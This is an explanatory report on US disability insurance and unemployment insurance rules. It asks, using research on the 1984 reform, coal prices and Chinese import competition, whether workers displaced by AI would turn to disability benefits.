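# Would workers displaced by AI turn to disability insurance rather than unemployment insurance?

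## How disability insurance and unemployment insurance work in the United States

Disability insurance and unemployment insurance are the main public programmes that replace the pay of Americans who stop working before retirement age. Unemployment insurance (UI) is for people who have lost a job and can still work. Disability insurance is for people whose health keeps them from working. Some people with health problems work until they lose their job and then apply for disability benefits. Economists have studied this response to recessions, import competition and factory automation. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2022 raises the question of whether workers displaced by AI would do the same. No published study appears to have measured the effect of AI on disability applications directly, so the evidence comes from earlier shocks, the programmes' rules and early data on workers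 in exposed occupations.

The federal government runs two disability programmes. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) pays monthly benefits to people who have worked and paid payroll tax for long enough and who can no longer do substantial work. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) pays a smaller benefit to people with low incomes and few assets who are disabled or at least 65, whether or not they have worked. The states run unemployment insurance (UI) under federal supervision.

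Most of the rules in the table below come from three Congressional Research Service briefs: *Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI)* (2026), *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025) and *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026). The share of pay that UI replaces comes from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Unemployment Insurance*.

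| | SSDI | SSI | UI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Workers and employers, through a payroll tax that totals 1.8 percent of earnings | The federal Treasury; some states add money | States, from taxes on employers; the federal government pays for administration |
| Who can claim | Workers below full retirement age with enough covered work | People with very low income and few assets | People with enough recent earnings |
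| What opens a claim | A condition that rules out substantial work and will last at least 12 months or end in death | For adults under 65, the same medical test | Loss of a job through no fault of the worker, who must be able to work, available and searching |
| Amount | Depends on career earnings | A flat maximum, less other income | About half of previous pay, up to a cap |
| How long it lasts | Until recovery, a return to substantial work, full retirement age or death | As long as both disability and need last | Up to 26 weeks in most states |
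| Health cover | Medicare, after 24 months of entitlement | Medicaid, in most states automatically | None |

The Social Security Administration's *Monthly Statistical Snapshot, July 2026* (2026) shows 6.99 million disabled workers on SSDI, with an average payment of $1,635 a month. SSI had 7.3 million recipients, including 3.8 million aged 18 to 64, whose payments averaged $785. About 1.1 million disabled people under 65 received both Social Security and SSI, usually because their Social Security benefit was small. The number of disabled workers on SSDI had fallen by roughly 109,000 from 7.1 million in January, consistent with a decline in applications since 2010.

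The Congressional Budget Office's *Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2026) gives a projected average UI benefit of $471 a week in fiscal year 2026 and an average claim length of 15.5 weeks. That benefit is about $2,040 a month, which is more than the average SSDI payment, partly because many UI claimants earned more than the typical SSDI recipient did. But it totals only about $7,300 over the whole claim, while the average disabled worker on SSDI receives $19,600 every year. Most disabled workers who leave SSDI do so because they reach full retirement age, when the government moves them to a retirement benefit of about the same size.

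### Who has SSDI cover

To be eligible for SSDI, a worker needs insured status, which requires covered work for about a quarter of adult life and for at least five of the ten years before the disability began. Younger workers need less covered work. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 162 million people had insured status in 2025.

Workers can earn SSDI credits with low earnings, but the credits must be recent. Each credit takes $1,970 of earnings in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026), so a worker who earns $7,880 that year gets the maximum of four. From age 31, a worker needs 20 credits from the last ten years. Someone with a long, steady career who stops working therefore loses SSDI coverage after about five years, and UI benefits don't earn credits.

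### The benefit formula

To set an SSDI benefit, the Social Security Administration first adjusts a worker's past earnings for the growth of national average wages. It then averages them over a number of years that depends mainly on age, from two years for someone disabled at 24 or younger to 35 years for someone disabled at 62 or older. The result is the average indexed monthly earnings, here called A. For people who become disabled in 2026, the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* gives this formula:

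Monthly benefit = 90% of A up to $1,286, plus 32% of A between $1,286 and $7,749, plus 15% of A above $7,749.

For people who become disabled in 2027, the two thresholds rise to $1,340 and $8,077. The law fixes the percentages but ties the thresholds to average wages.

The formula favours low earners because it counts the first slice of everyone's earnings at 90 percent, and that slice is a larger share of a low wage than of a high one. A worker whose career average is $2,800 a month gets $1,157.40 from the first $1,286 and $484.48 from the remaining $1,514. The benefit is $1,641.80 after rounding down, a replacement rate (a benefit divided by the earnings it replaces) of 59 percent. A worker with a career average of $8,000 a month gets $3,263.20, or 41 percent. The Congressional Research Service did the same calculation for typical careers of people born in 1960 and found replacement rates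 from 83 percent for a very low earner to 29 percent for someone who always earned the taxable maximum.

Unlike disability insurance, unemployment insurance (UI) replaces a roughly constant share of recent pay, about half, until the benefit reaches the state's cap. Above the cap, the share falls quickly as pay rises. Both programmes pay far less than a professional salary.

SSI benefits don't depend on past earnings. The maximum in 2026 is $994 a month for one person, and the Social Security Administration limits countable assets to $2,000 for an individual and $3,000 for a couple. A person whose modest savings exceed the limit has to spend down to that limit before receiving SSI.

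### The five steps of a disability decision

SSDI and SSI use the same definition of disability for adults. Applicants file with the Social Security Administration, and a federally funded state agency makes the medical decision. Its examiners follow a fixed sequence of steps and stop at the first one that decides the case. The Congressional Research Service describes the steps as follows.

1. The first test is current work. An applicant who earns more than a set monthly amount is not disabled in the eyes of the law, however ill he or she may be. The limit in 2026 is $1,690 a month, or $2,830 for SSDI applicants who are blind. The legal term for work above it is "substantial gainful activity".

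2. The examiner then checks that a physical or mental condition significantly limits basic work activities, and that it has lasted or will probably last at least a year, or will probably end in death. SSDI pays nothing for partial or short-term disability.

3. Next comes a comparison with a federal list of conditions so severe that they would stop anyone from working. An applicant who matches the list, or whose condition is medically equal to an entry on it, qualifies at once.

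4. For everyone else the examiner estimates the most that the applicant can still do for eight hours a day, five days a week: how much lifting, how long on the feet, how well he or she can follow instructions. If that is enough for any job the applicant held in the past five years, the claim fails. The job counts both as the applicant did it and as employers generally organise it.

5. At the last step the examiner decides whether someone of the applicant's age, schooling and work history could move into a different kind of job, one that employers across the country offer in significant numbers. Here the burden of proof shifts, and the agency has to provide the evidence that such work exists.

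Many claims are decided at step 5, the last step. Among SSDI claims filed in 2022, 47 percent of approvals were made at this step, based on a combination of health and vocational factors, while 50 percent rested on medical factors alone. Step 5 also produced 36 percent of denials, compared with 22 percent at step 2 and 8 percent at step 4. About 1.6 million people applied for SSDI as workers that year, and state agencies approved 34.6 percent of those who received an initial decision. Some of the others won later on appeal.

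Disability examiners rely mainly on the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* to judge which jobs exist and what they demand. The Labor Department last updated this catalogue of more than 12,000 occupations in 1991. The Social Security Administration committed over $300 million to a replacement between 2012 and 2024 but has not yet fully put it into use.

### Why ages 50 and 55 matter

The vocational rules determine how age, education and past work count alongside health at step 5. Social Security regulations set them out as a grid, which combines an applicant's age, education and skills with the heaviest work he or she can still manage: sedentary (mostly sitting, lifting no more than 10 pounds), light (up to 20 pounds, often with much standing) or medium (up to 50 pounds). The premise is that an older person with few transferable skills will find it hard to move into a new kind of work, even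 if physically capable of it.

The table shows the results for one type of applicant, a high-school graduate who has done only unskilled work and can't go back to it.

| Age | Limited to sedentary work | Limited to light work | Able to do medium work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | Not disabled | Not disabled | Not disabled |
| 50 to 54 | Disabled | Not disabled | Not disabled |
| 55 and over | Disabled | Disabled | Not disabled |

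So two people with the same spinal condition, education and work history can get opposite decisions because one is 54 and the other is 55. Even after turning 55, someone can be denied at step 5 if their skills transfer to other jobs within their physical limits, which is relevant to office workers.

In December 2024, about 80 percent of disabled workers on SSDI were 50 or older. That fits these rules, although worsening health with age would produce much of the same pattern anyway. Muscle and bone disorders were the most common diagnoses in this older group, while mental disorders were the most common among younger recipients.

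### A laid-off packer

A hypothetical case shows how the two systems fit together. A warehouse packer, born in November 1969, has a high-school diploma and has done no other work in the past five years. His job involves lifting boxes of up to 50 pounds, and his back has been bad for years. He earns $3,000 a month, and his career average under the SSDI formula is $2,800 a month. The warehouse lays him off on Friday, 30 January 2026, when he is 56.

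He claims UI on the Monday. His weekly benefit is $346, half of his weekly pay. In a state that pays for 26 weeks, with no unpaid first week, his benefits last until 1 August and total $8,996. Arkansas pays for at most 12 weeks, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*, so there his benefits would stop in late April after $4,152. In a severe enough recession, a federal-state extension can add 13 or 20 weeks, as the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* explains.

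To keep his UI, the packer has to be able to work, available and looking, but to get SSDI he has to be unable to do substantial work. No federal rule bars a person from claiming both, though a judge may later hold the UI claim against him. The grid makes the two claims easier to reconcile. Under the regulations, a 56-year-old with his background who is limited to light work counts as disabled, yet he can honestly look for light work and take it if an employer offers it.

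He finds nothing, and on 3 August 2026 he applies for SSDI, giving 31 January as the date his disability began. SSDI pays nothing for the first five full months of disability, February to June, so the first month he could receive benefits for is July. He loses no benefits by waiting until August to apply, because SSDI can pay for up to a year before the application. His benefit would be $1,641 a month, rising to $1,700 in January 2027 with the 3.6 percent increase announced in the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026).

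Suppose the state agency denies his claim in March 2027. The examiner accepts that his back is bad but thinks he can still lift 50 pounds and therefore still pack, so the claim ends at step 4. He has 60 days to ask for a reconsideration, in which a different examiner at the state agency reviews the file. That examiner also denies the claim in September. On 1 October 2027 he asks for a hearing before an administrative law judge, a Social Security Administration official who can question him and call a vocational expert. The average wait for a hearing was 274 days in January 2026. At that pace, his hearing would be in early July 2028.

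The judge reads newer scans and concludes that the claimant can lift no more than 20 pounds. At step 4, the judge finds that he can no longer work as a packer. At step 5, he counts as disabled under the grid because he is over 55, unskilled and limited to light work. The judge approves the claim in September 2028. He receives back pay for July 2026 to August 2028, about $44,000 before any further cost-of-living increase, and his Medicare coverage is backdated to July 2028. If the judge had refused, he could have appealed to the agency's Appeals Council and then to a federal district court.

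The packer therefore received no benefits from either programme for two years. SSI could not ordinarily have supported him during the wait, because it uses the same medical decision. He could take a part-time job, but earning more than the monthly limit would undermine his claim. Waits at the first stage may be getting shorter. CPA Practice Advisor's *Social Security Cuts Backlog of Disability Claims by 30%* (2026) reports fewer than 830,000 pending initial claims.

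If he were approved, SSDI would make 124 monthly payments from July 2026 until he turns 67 in November 2036. These would be worth about $200,000 at 2026 prices, compared with $9,000 from UI. SSDI would also pay more per month than early retirement. If he claimed a retirement benefit at 62, he would get 70 percent of the full amount for life, whereas disabled workers receive all of it.

### What losing a job changes

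Losing a job does not qualify anyone for SSDI. At step 5, the examiner considers whether suitable jobs exist in significant numbers somewhere in the country. It makes no difference whether any of them are near the applicant's home, whether any are vacant, or whether an employer would hire the applicant. If the packer's back were healthy, he would have no claim even if every warehouse in his county closed.

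The layoff leaves him with less to lose by applying. While he has the job, his earnings of $3,000 a month disqualify him at step 1. To apply, he would have to quit or cut his hours drastically and give up about $15,000 in wages over the five-month wait. He would then have roughly a one-in-three chance of approval at the first decision, and if approved he would receive a little over half his old pay. Few people with a tolerable job would apply on those terms. After the layoff, the wages are gone whether or not he applies, and applying mostly means turning down work while he waits. Economists call him a conditional applicant, meaning someone with a health limitation who works while a job is available and applies for disability benefits only after losing it.

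A layoff can also change the outcome of a disability claim. Without the layoff, the claim would not have reached steps 2 to 5. Time out of work also moves people past the age thresholds in the rules. A packer who loses his job at 53 and is limited to light work is denied at step 5, but if he is still out of work at 55 with the same back problem, he qualifies.

*Trends in Social Security Disability Insurance*, a 2019 briefing paper by Social Security Administration staff, separates the workers whom a recession pushes onto SSDI into two groups. Some would otherwise have kept working until retirement and never claimed. Others would have claimed anyway months or years later, and because they claim early, new awards dip afterwards. A count of awards in the first years after a shock therefore overstates the lasting increase.

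The same paper points to an effect in the other direction. A person who stays unemployed long enough loses insured status and cannot collect SSDI for a disability that begins afterward. The paper describes the effect on total awards as probably small, though nobody has measured it. The packer would lose insured status in early 2031, five years after his last month of work. If his back gave out in 2032, he could apply only for SSI, and only after his savings had fallen below $2,000.

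## 1984 to 2003: looser screening, falling wages and the idea of hidden unemployment

The share of Americans aged 25 to 64 on SSDI rose from 2.2 percent in 1985 to 4.1 percent in 2005. By most measures, people's health improved over that period, so economists looked for causes in the programme's rules and the job market. Many came to see SSDI as a programme that people with health problems ended up on after losing work. Autor and Duggan (2006), in *The Growth in the Social Security Disability Rolls*, named three main causes: a 1984 law that loosened screening, benefits that replaced a growing share of low wages, and women's entry into paid work, which gave more people insured status. The ageing of the baby boomers had added little by then.

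### The 1984 reform

The 1984 law reversed a crackdown that had caused a public backlash. SSDI spending exceeded revenue by 25 percent in 1977, and state agencies began to apply the medical rules more strictly. The denial rate for first applications rose by 30 percent in three years. Between 1980 and 1983, the Social Security Administration also reviewed existing recipients and stopped benefits for more than 380,000 people, 40 percent of those it reviewed.

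The 1984 law kept the legal definition of disability but changed how examiners had to apply it. Previously, they mainly checked whether a diagnosis matched the federal list of severe conditions. Now they also had to consider whether the applicant could function in a workplace, give weight to reported pain, use less strict criteria for mental illness, and consider whether several minor conditions together amounted to a disability. They had to give evidence from the applicant's own doctor more weight than the agency's medical examination, unless other medical evidence contradicted the doctor's.

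As a result, more cases depended on applicants' age, schooling and work history. Strictly medical grounds accounted for 82 percent of initial awards in the year before the reform and 58 percent in 2000. Counting awards won on appeal as well, the share in 2000 was 40 percent.

The reform also lengthened the average stay on SSDI by letting in more people with back pain and mental illness, which have fairly low death rates. About one recipient in eight left the programme in 1985, compared with one in fourteen in 2004. The number of recipients grew from 2.6 million to 6.5 million in the 21 years after the law passed. Autor and Duggan expected the share of adults on SSDI to level off at about 6.5 percent. The share never got that high, and NBER's *Accounting for the Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment* (2026) shows enrolment falling after about 2013.

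### Why benefits rose relative to low wages

SSDI also became more attractive to low-paid workers without any further act of Congress, because the benefit formula follows average wages and wages at the bottom were growing more slowly than the average.

If average wages rise by 20 percent while the pay of a worker with a career average of $2,800 a month stays the same, the slice of earnings that the formula replaces at 90 percent grows from $1,286 to $1,543. The worker's monthly benefit rises from $1,642 to $1,791, and the replacement rate from 59 to 64 percent. The actual increase would be larger, because the formula also adjusts past earnings for the growth of average wages.

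### Working, searching or applying

Autor and Duggan had already connected these changes to job loss in a 2003 paper, *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment*. In their model, a person with a health problem chooses between working, searching for a job and applying for SSDI, which have values W, S and A. Each value depends on money, on how hard work is with the health problem, and on the chance of success. Having a job is worth more than looking for one, so W is always greater than S, which leaves three possible rankings.

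| Ranking | While employed | After a layoff |
|---|---|---|
| W > S > A | Works | Searches |
| W > A > S | Works | Applies |
| A > W > S | Quits and applies | Applies |

The middle row describes the conditional applicant. The layoff takes away W, the best option, and leaves a choice between A and S, although the person's health has not changed.

Suppose the laid-off packer's old job paid $3,000 a month, a new job would pay $2,400, and he has a 50 percent chance of eventually winning an SSDI benefit of $1,641. Counting only money and ignoring the wait, applying is worth about $820 a month. He would not have quit his old job for that. After the layoff, searching is worth $2,400 times his chance of finding work, so applying is the better choice if that chance is below 34 percent.

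If looser screening raises his chance of approval to 70 percent, the cut-off rises from 34 to 48 percent. If the pay on offer drops to $2,000 instead, the cut-off rises to 41 percent. Either change turns more workers into conditional applicants, but the effect on claims doesn't appear until they lose their jobs.

The model therefore predicts that layoffs after 1984 pushed more people out of the labour force than earlier layoffs did. Autor and Duggan tested this by comparing states between 1978 and 1998. Poor health in a state could cause both low employment and many disability claims, so they used a shift-share design, which predicts each state's job losses from its earlier mix of industries and how each industry fared nationally. To measure the effect of more generous benefits, they used the fact that a single national formula replaces a larger share of a worker's pay in low-wage states.

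Autor and Duggan focused on people without a high-school diploma, who are especially likely to receive SSDI. After 1984, those who lost their jobs were about twice as likely to leave the labour force as before. The official unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so these exits lowered it, which is why economists describe SSDI as hidden unemployment. They estimated that this reduced the rate by half a percentage point, or about 700,000 people at the time.

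The half-point figure is uncertain because it depends on the assumption that people who left the labour force would otherwise have kept looking for work. The estimates based on benefit generosity are also imprecise. For men after 1984, they are consistent with SSDI having had no effect on employment.

### Coal prices and falling wages

Coal prices provide a cleaner test, because they don't depend on the health of the local workforce. They soared in the 1970s and collapsed in the 1980s, and earnings in the coal counties of Appalachia rose and fell with them. Black, Daniel and Sanders (2002), in *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs*, found that disability payments moved in the opposite direction to earnings, with SSDI payments rising by 3 to 4 percent and SSI payments by 4 to 7 percent when local earnings fell by 10 percent. Payments fell during the boom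 even though more mining probably meant more injuries.

Black and colleagues also found a much stronger response to permanent changes in earnings than to temporary ones. This makes sense if pursuing a claim means spending months out of work. A miner who expects the pit to reopen next year has little reason to do that, while one who expects it to stay closed has much less to lose.

Mining areas have many workers in poor health, so the response in the country as a whole could be weaker. In *The Disability Option*, Michaud and Wiczer (2018) estimated the national effect by simulating the working lives of American men from 1984 to 2013. The men work in 16 broad occupations, each with its own health risks, wage trend and risk of layoff, and decide whether to apply for SSDI. Jobs with heavy physical demands tended to have both high health risks and falling wages. In the simulation, falling wages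 accounted for about a quarter of new awards before 2000 and only 4 percent afterwards. Recessions added little in either period.

In the simulation, when wages in an occupation fall, disability insurance applications from men aged 45 to 65 with a health limitation rise about six times as much as those from healthy men of the same age. A layoff raises applications by similar amounts in both groups but leads to few extra awards. Laid-off workers also remain more likely to apply for several years, because they tend to earn less in their next job.

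Michaud and Wiczer also looked at survey data on men who had joined SSDI. About 78 percent had earnings in the bottom fifth during the previous five years, compared with 22 percent of all men aged 45 to 60. The men who joined SSDI were no more likely than other men to have been laid off in that time. Many seem to have joined after years of low pay rather than directly after a layoff. But the comparison probably understates the role of layoffs, because people who have already stopped working to apply can't be laid off.

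The simulation leaves out the value of Medicare and also women, who accounted for much of SSDI's growth. It holds the screening rules constant because Michaud and Wiczer think that rule changes did not cause that growth. Autor and Duggan, by contrast, consider the 1984 reform the most important cause. One result supports Autor and Duggan. With constant rules, the simulated rise in awards based on age, education and past work is far smaller than the actual one, and those are the awards that looser screening would be expected to increase.

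### How a layoff leads to a claim

There are at least four routes from losing a job to claiming disability benefits:

- Applying costs less, as in the packer's case, because the wages are already gone.
- The worker loses an arrangement that made the job manageable. An employer may have let someone with a bad back sit down, take extra breaks or leave the heaviest boxes to others. The next employer may refuse, so a person who could do the old job may be unable to do a similar one elsewhere.
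- Health insurance often ends with the job, and SSDI eventually brings Medicare. Autor and Duggan calculated that a typical award to a 50-year-old in 2005 was worth $150,000 in cash benefits, and more than $245,000 with Medicare. They proposed wider access to public health insurance so that people who could work would have less reason to seek SSDI. This motive was probably stronger before 2014, when insurers could still turn away people with existing conditions.
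- Losing a job can make people ill. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), followed men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. Their death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after the layoff, and still 10 to 15 percent higher 20 years later.

The coal study and the comparison of states can't separate these routes, because they measure payments, applications and exits from the labour force but not people's reasons for applying. The difference matters for the idea of hidden unemployment, because someone whose layoff leads to serious illness is disabled in the ordinary sense, while someone who applies mainly for the money or the health insurance might have kept looking for work if SSDI had been harder to get.

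### Would recipients otherwise be working?

Economists have argued since 1980 about how many SSDI recipients would work without their benefits. Donald Parsons attributed the entire fall in employment among older men to SSDI, because men who could replace more of their pay with benefits were less likely to work. But the benefit formula replaces the largest share of pay for low earners, who tend to work less anyway.

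In 1989, John Bound proposed a different comparison, between recipients and rejected applicants. Rejected applicants are probably healthier than recipients, so their employment rate should be an upper limit on the share of recipients who would work without benefits. He concluded that employment among male recipients aged 45 to 64 in the 1970s would have been at most 35 percentage points higher without SSDI. On that estimate, the programme explained about a quarter of the fall in older men's employment.

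Parsons objected that the application process itself keeps people out of work. Applicants have to stay below the earnings limit, often through long appeals, and may lose skills and contacts while they wait. Some rejected applicants might therefore have kept working if they had never applied. If so, Bound's ceiling is too low for the whole programme's effect.

*Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) compares applicants with similar conditions who got different decisions by chance. State agencies assigned most claims to whichever examiner was available, and some examiners approved more claims than others. Later differences in how much the applicants worked could therefore be attributed to the benefits.

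Maestas and colleagues divided applicants from 2005 and 2006 into three groups. About 57 percent would eventually have received benefits whichever examiner handled their case, and about 20 percent would not have. The remaining 23 percent were borderline cases whose outcome depended on the examiner. These applicants were more likely to be young, to have low past earnings and to have mental health conditions.

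Without benefits, employment among the borderline applicants who received them would have been 28 percentage points higher two years later. The effect ranged from 50 points for people with the mildest conditions to zero for those with the most severe. Of every 100 applicants, 23 were borderline, so benefits would have kept about six of them out of work. Those six would mostly have had modest pay. Average earnings across the borderline group, counting people who earned nothing, would have been only $3,781 a year higher without benefits.

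Appeals offer a similar comparison, because hearing offices assign cases to judges more or less at random. French and Song (2014), in *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply*, found that benefits reduced labour force participation by 26 percentage points three years after the decision. The effect was smaller for older people, college graduates and people with mental illness. Over 60 percent of applicants whom a judge turned down later won benefits, so many had a reason to stay out of work after losing.

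Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2024), in *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Targeting and Employment*, repeated this analysis with about four million appeals decided between 2007 and 2015. Benefits reduced employment by 15 percentage points. Among borderline applicants whom a judge turned down, only 26.5 percent had any earnings four years later, and 11.8 percent earned more than the SSDI limit. About 86 percent of applicants in the study had earnings six to ten years before applying. The rules had tightened since the 1990s, and the study's estimated effect on earnings was 12 to 15 percent smaller than French and Song's.

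These results rule out the idea that most recipients are healthy people who would have jobs without SSDI. They can be reconciled with Autor and Duggan's half-point estimate because a rejected applicant who looks for work and finds none counts as unemployed in the official figures but as not working in the examiner and judge studies. SSDI can therefore lower the unemployment rate without taking many people out of jobs. In their 2006 paper, Autor and Duggan compared the programme to long-term unemployment insurance "for the unemployable", meaning people whom employers won't hire given their health, age and skills.

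The Becker Friedman Institute's *Beyond Health* argues that disability programmes insure people against much more than bad health, and that this is central to their value. On that view, a benefit that reaches people with both a health problem and poor job prospects is useful, even if Congress designed it only for the health problem.

The examiner and judge studies also leave out the people who matter most after a wave of layoffs: marginal applicants, who apply only because economic conditions have changed. The studies cover borderline applicants, whose award depends on who decides the case, whatever their reason for applying. The two groups probably overlap. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2021) estimate that about 40 percent of applicants have at least some ability to work, and suggest that economic conditions may influence whether these people apply. But a marginal applicant who has just lost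 a steady job may be more employable than the average borderline applicant, especially before spending a year or two out of work waiting for a decision.

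## 1990 to 2011: import competition from China

Import competition from China is the best-documented case of job losses adding to the disability rolls. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) studied the years from 1990 to 2007, when annual imports from China grew from $26 billion to $330 billion at 2007 prices. It compared places whose industries competed with Chinese goods to places whose industries mostly did not. In the more exposed places, more people became unemployed, more left the labour force and more received SSDI. Annual spending on SSDI also rose by more than twice as much as spending on UI.

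### How a shift-share design works

Factories close for many reasons, so comparing towns that lost factories with towns that kept them would not isolate the effect of imports. The shift-share design, which Autor and Duggan had applied to states, uses only the losses predicted from a town's earlier mix of industries.

In a hypothetical country, furniture making and food processing each employ 100,000 people. Two of its towns, Ashby and Brill, each have 10,000 workers, 1,500 of them in factories. Ashby has 1,200 furniture workers and 300 food workers, while Brill has 200 furniture workers and 1,300 food workers.

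1. Measure the shock to each industry. Over ten years, annual imports of Chinese furniture rise by $1.1 billion, or $11,000 for each furniture worker in the country. Food imports rise by $100 million, or $1,000 per food worker.

2. Divide the shock among the towns according to their starting workforce. Ashby's share is 1,200 × $11,000 plus 300 × $1,000, which is $13.5 million, or $1,350 for each of its 10,000 workers. The same sum for Brill gives $350. Ashby's exposure is $1,000 higher, even though both towns have the same number of factory workers.

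3. Remove the effect of American demand. In a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture of every kind, so imports rise while Ashby's factories also do well. Imports would then look less harmful than they are. Autor and colleagues therefore predicted exposure from China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, and from each place's industries ten years earlier. They relied only on the part of American import growth that this prediction explained.

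4. Compare what happened next. If factory workers fall by 2 percentage points as a share of working-age adults in Ashby and by 1.4 points in Brill, the estimated effect of $1,000 in extra exposure is 0.6 points. Anything that affected both towns equally, such as a national recession, drops out.

The study covered 397 manufacturing industries and 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that each form a local labour market. Between 2000 and 2007, exposure to Chinese imports grew by about $1,000 more per worker in a zone at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th. The effect of a $1,000 increase per worker is therefore roughly the difference between a heavily exposed zone and a lightly exposed one.

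The comparison shows the effect of imports only if Ashby and Brill would have changed in the same way without them, after adjusting for measured differences such as education. This assumption would be wrong if furniture workers were already in worse health, or if new machines were replacing them at the same time. The results would also be misleading if laid-off workers moved away, because conditions in Ashby would then look better than those of the people who left. Autor and colleagues found no clear effect on local population, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

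### Where the lost jobs showed up

For every 10,000 working-age adults, an extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced the number employed by about 77, including about 60 in manufacturing. The number unemployed rose by 22, and the number neither working nor looking for work rose by 55. The number receiving SSDI rose by about 8.

So there was roughly one additional SSDI recipient for every ten people no longer in work. Even in this case, most people who left the labour force did not end up on SSDI. The figures exclude applicants who were denied benefits. They are also net changes in local totals, so the new recipients were not necessarily the people who had lost jobs.

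Employment fell by 111 per 10,000 among people who had never been to college, compared with 42 per 10,000 among people with at least some college education. People leaving the labour force accounted for 84 percent of the fall in employment among those aged 50 to 64, compared with 68 percent among those aged 16 to 34.

### Disability payments and unemployment payments

The table shows how much annual government payments per resident rose for each extra $1,000 of imports per worker. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors in *The China Syndrome*. Trade Adjustment Assistance is a federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition.

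| Type of payment | Rise per resident | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 | −$4.94 to $41.48 |
| Social Security retirement | $10.00 | −$0.68 to $20.68 |
| SSDI | $8.40 | $4.07 to $12.73 |
| SSI, cash welfare and food aid | $7.20 | $2.59 to $11.81 |
| Education and training aid | $3.71 | $0.89 to $6.53 |
| UI | $3.42 | −$1.01 to $7.85 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 | −$0.10 to $0.56 |
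| All payments, including types not listed | $57.73 | $21.65 to $93.81 |

Import competition from China raised SSDI payments, in dollars, about two and a half times as much as UI payments and more than thirty times as much as Trade Adjustment Assistance. Some of the medical and SSI spending probably went to disabled people too. But the ranges for SSDI and UI overlap, so the gap between them is uncertain.

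These amounts do not show whether more people turned to UI or SSDI. The study compared annual payments in 1990, 2000 and 2007. Someone who lost a job in 2002 and drew UI for six months had no effect on the 2007 figure, while someone who joined SSDI in 2003 was probably still receiving it. Because SSDI payments last longer, one award like the laid-off packer's also costs as much as 22 UI claims like his. The pattern in the table could therefore have occurred even if many more workers claimed UI than SSDI.

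SSDI payments rose more than UI payments in absolute terms but less in percentage terms, because SSDI was already the larger programme. UI payments rose by about 3.5 percent and SSDI payments by 2 percent.

Neither programme replaced much of the lost income. Household wages fell by $549 a year per working-age adult, while all additional government payments came to $58 per resident, or about $90 per working-age adult.

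### Objections to the design

Manufacturing had been declining for decades, so the exposed places might have lost jobs anyway. To test this, Autor and colleagues checked whether the growth in imports after 1990 was correlated with changes in manufacturing employment before 1990. In the 1980s there was almost no relationship, and in the 1970s the places that would later face the most competition did slightly better than others. The test is good evidence about factory jobs but weaker evidence about SSDI, because it did not cover whether disability rolls were already growing faster in those places.

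Automation is harder to rule out. If new technology was replacing workers in the same industries across all rich countries, data on Chinese exports to Germany or Japan would not separate its effects from those of Chinese competition. Autor and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully reject this explanation, and labour-intensive industries such as clothing and furniture were vulnerable to both. But Chinese exports grew partly because of changes within China, including market reforms and manufacturing productivity growth of 8 percent a year from 1998 to 2007, about twice the American rate. The results also held when the researchers accounted for how many local jobs consisted of routine tasks.

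Demand in rich countries may also have moved together, as it did for mobile phones and building materials, which would make the harm from imports look smaller than it was. To check for this, the researchers compared China's exports with American exports to the same markets, which cancels out changes in the buyers' demand. On this measure the effects were smaller, but employment still fell and government payments still rose.

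The margins of error in *The China Syndrome* may be misleading because they allow for links between places within a state but not between similar places far apart. Two furniture towns in different states, for example, face the same shock, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026) note in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* that the usual standard errors can be misleading when a few industries dominate such a design. *The China Syndrome* draws on many industries, which reduces this risk. Leaving out clothing, footwear and textiles reduced its estimated effect on manufacturing employment only from 0.60 to 0.51 percentage points.

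Because the design measures differences between places, it also misses anything that affected the whole country, including possible gains from cheaper goods. If the local estimate did apply nationally, and about half of the growth in imports came from changes in China, as Autor and colleagues calculated, import competition would explain only about 6 percent of the increase in the share of working-age adults on SSDI between 1990 and 2007, despite its clear effect in the places it hit.

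### Following individual workers

Area totals cannot show what happened to a particular worker, but *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) used Social Security records to follow 508,129 people from 1992 to 2007. All were born between 1943 and 1970 and had earned at least a full-time minimum wage in each of the four years before 1992. The study grouped them by the industry they worked in at the start, even if they later left it.

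Over 16 years, manufacturing workers in industries heavily exposed to Chinese imports (the 75th percentile of exposure) earned less than similar workers in lightly exposed industries (the 25th percentile). The total difference was 46 percent of a year's pay at the start of the period. Most of it came from the more exposed workers earning less in the years they worked, because few spent a whole calendar year without a job.

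Import competition slightly increased the use of SSDI. The more exposed workers were about 0.6 percentage points more likely to receive it at some point, and they spent an extra half-month with SSDI as their main income. The average manufacturing worker spent about five months with SSDI as their main income. The extra benefits replaced only about 5 percent of the lost earnings.

Import competition had a larger effect on workers with a weaker attachment to work. When Autor and colleagues added about 372,000 people with low or irregular earnings to their sample, the estimated effect on the chance of receiving SSDI more than doubled. These workers were also more likely to stop working altogether.

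Lower-paid workers also lost far more. Workers in the bottom third of earners for their age lost about 1.2 years' pay, the middle third lost about two-thirds of a year's pay, and the top third lost almost nothing. All three groups earned less from their original employer. The best paid made up the difference, mostly by moving out of manufacturing, while the lowest paid often moved to other factories that imports hit later. The breakdown by pay covers earnings and employment but not SSDI. Low earners probably had the most reason to apply for SSDI, given their larger losses and the benefit formula.

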